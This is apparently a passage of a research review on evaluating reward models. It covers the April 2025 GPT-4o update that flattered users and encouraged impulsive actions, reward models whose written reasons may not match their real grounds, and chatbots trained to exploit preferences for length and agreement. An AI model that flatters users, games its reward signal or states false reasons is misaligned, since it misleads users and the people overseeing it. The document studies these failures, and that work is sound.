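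In the part on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The leading reward model also does worst on this part, scoring 66.3% compared with 98.4% on Focus. Cues that inflate the other scores could explain the gap, but following precise instructions may also be harder to judge. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on these data, so their results show which shortcuts are available but not whether any model uses them.

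### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trusted good test results over its own testers' doubts. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

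The update did well on most offline evaluations, which test abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat on prepared examples. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the OpenAI experts who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against the good results, and it chose to release the update.

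The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

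OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test had the same weakness as the ratings because it relied largely on what users liked at the time.

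The case shows that a model can have favourable metrics and still have a serious fault that some people notice in conversation. We can't tell from it how often such impressions are right, because OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates felt wrong to a tester but turned out to be fine. The testers also judged the model's behaviour without being given an explanation of why it answered as it did, so the case supports careful qualitative inspection but is not evidence that explanations help.

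OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and A/B tests look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy. Before the release, a test like *SWAY*, run on the old and new versions, could have measured the change that made testers vaguely uneasy.

### Written reasons as explanations

A list of influential words poorly explains why one long answer scores higher than another. Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out their reasons before they pick an answer. These reasons are easy to read, and two groups have studied whether they reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't show.

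In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A reward model compares two answers, a kind one that uses bullet points and a cold, clinical one. It picks the kind answer but gives the bullet points as its reason. The choice counts as correct, yet a chatbot trained on such judgements might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

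The researchers compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks. Among the pairs each model ranked correctly, they calculated how often its reasons did not match a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Mismatched reasons, RRM-32B | Mismatched reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
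| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

They then used each one to train the same chatbot. The scores from both reward models rose steadily during training. On separate tests, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed in quality. A developer comparing accuracy would have had no good reason to prefer either reward model, but one comparing the written reasons would have had reason to pick Qwen3-14B. However, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons only after seeing this result, so they did not use them to make the choice.

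Across all the reward models they used for training, the share of pairs with both a correct choice and matching reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the chatbot's final performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. Much of this difference seems to be due to RRM-32B. In the paper's final averages for the six chatbots trained with other reward models, the correlation with accuracy is 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark. The correlation with the combined measure is still higher, at 0.81 to 0.92, but six chatbots are too few to be confident about the difference.

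The reference explanations are another weakness. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote them and judged whether other models' reasons matched. On two of the benchmarks, it had the correct choice to work from. On HelpSteer3, it combined the reasons of several human reviewers. Lai and colleagues report that they checked its judgements against human ones. But there can be more than one good reason to prefer an answer, and this method may favour models that reason like Gemini.

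In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied more directly on people. They split human reviewers' reasons into separate points, asked 19 language models for their five main reasons, and counted how many of the human points each model found. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for matching human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of under 100 characters. o3 identified that one answer broke the limit, while o3-mini gave the other answer credit for a heading that claimed to respect it. Even the best models found only about 40% of the human points. The ranking was similar on a separate set of creative writing with different reviewers.

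A model choosing between two answers can easily be right for a bad reason, because a guess succeeds half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often picked the preferred answer with a flawed critique, but very rarely solved a mathematics problem correctly with invalid reasoning.

All these comparisons measure plausibility, not faithfulness, although Lai and colleagues call their combined measure a "fidelity score". A reward model's explanation could cite bullet points when its choice depended on the kind tone, or cite kindness when its choice depended on length. A developer can test this by editing the answers. If the explanation cites bullet points, and removing them from the kind answer without changing its words makes the model switch to the cold one, the stated reason was at least partly true. If the model's choice stays the same, the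 stated reason was probably false.

The difference matters most when developers train a model to give better reasons, because the reasons may improve more than the judgements, as they did with Dembinsky and colleagues' heat maps. Lai and colleagues got more encouraging results with Qwen3-14B. When they trained it only to choose correctly, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only for a correct choice with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and mismatches fell to 29.2%. The chatbot trained with this version averaged 61.7 on the final tests, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the accuracy-only version. With a smaller model, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6 respectively. The training therefore improved more than the wording of the reasons, though this doesn't prove that any particular reason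 is faithful.

### Features inside the model

Concept-based explanations, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, could in principle show whether either of two reward models responds to length or flattery. A developer would not then need to trust what the model writes about itself.

*BiasReducer* learns internal representations of attributes that the researchers name in advance, then edits the reward model to reduce its dependence on them. It reports consistent gains over earlier methods with five reward models on three benchmarks. Because the edits change the model's scores, they are better evidence that the model relies on an attribute than a pattern that merely accompanies the attribute. But a gain on a benchmark doesn't show that an edit affected only the attribute it targeted. The method also repairs a reward model rather than choosing between two.

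Internal patterns for different biases can be hard to tell apart. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Beigi and others in which answers that exploited preferences for length and for agreement occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind of answer also detected the other, and a chatbot trained to exploit one preference exploited both more. A developer who saw this detector respond could not tell whether the problem was wordiness or flattery. Length alone does not explain the overlap, since sycophantic answers are not always longer. In another study the paper cites, training a chatbot to be warmer made it more sycophantic but shortened its answers from 877 characters to 734.

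A developer who finds such a pattern in only one of two reward models therefore still needs to edit some answers, adding padding to one set and agreement to another, before choosing a model.
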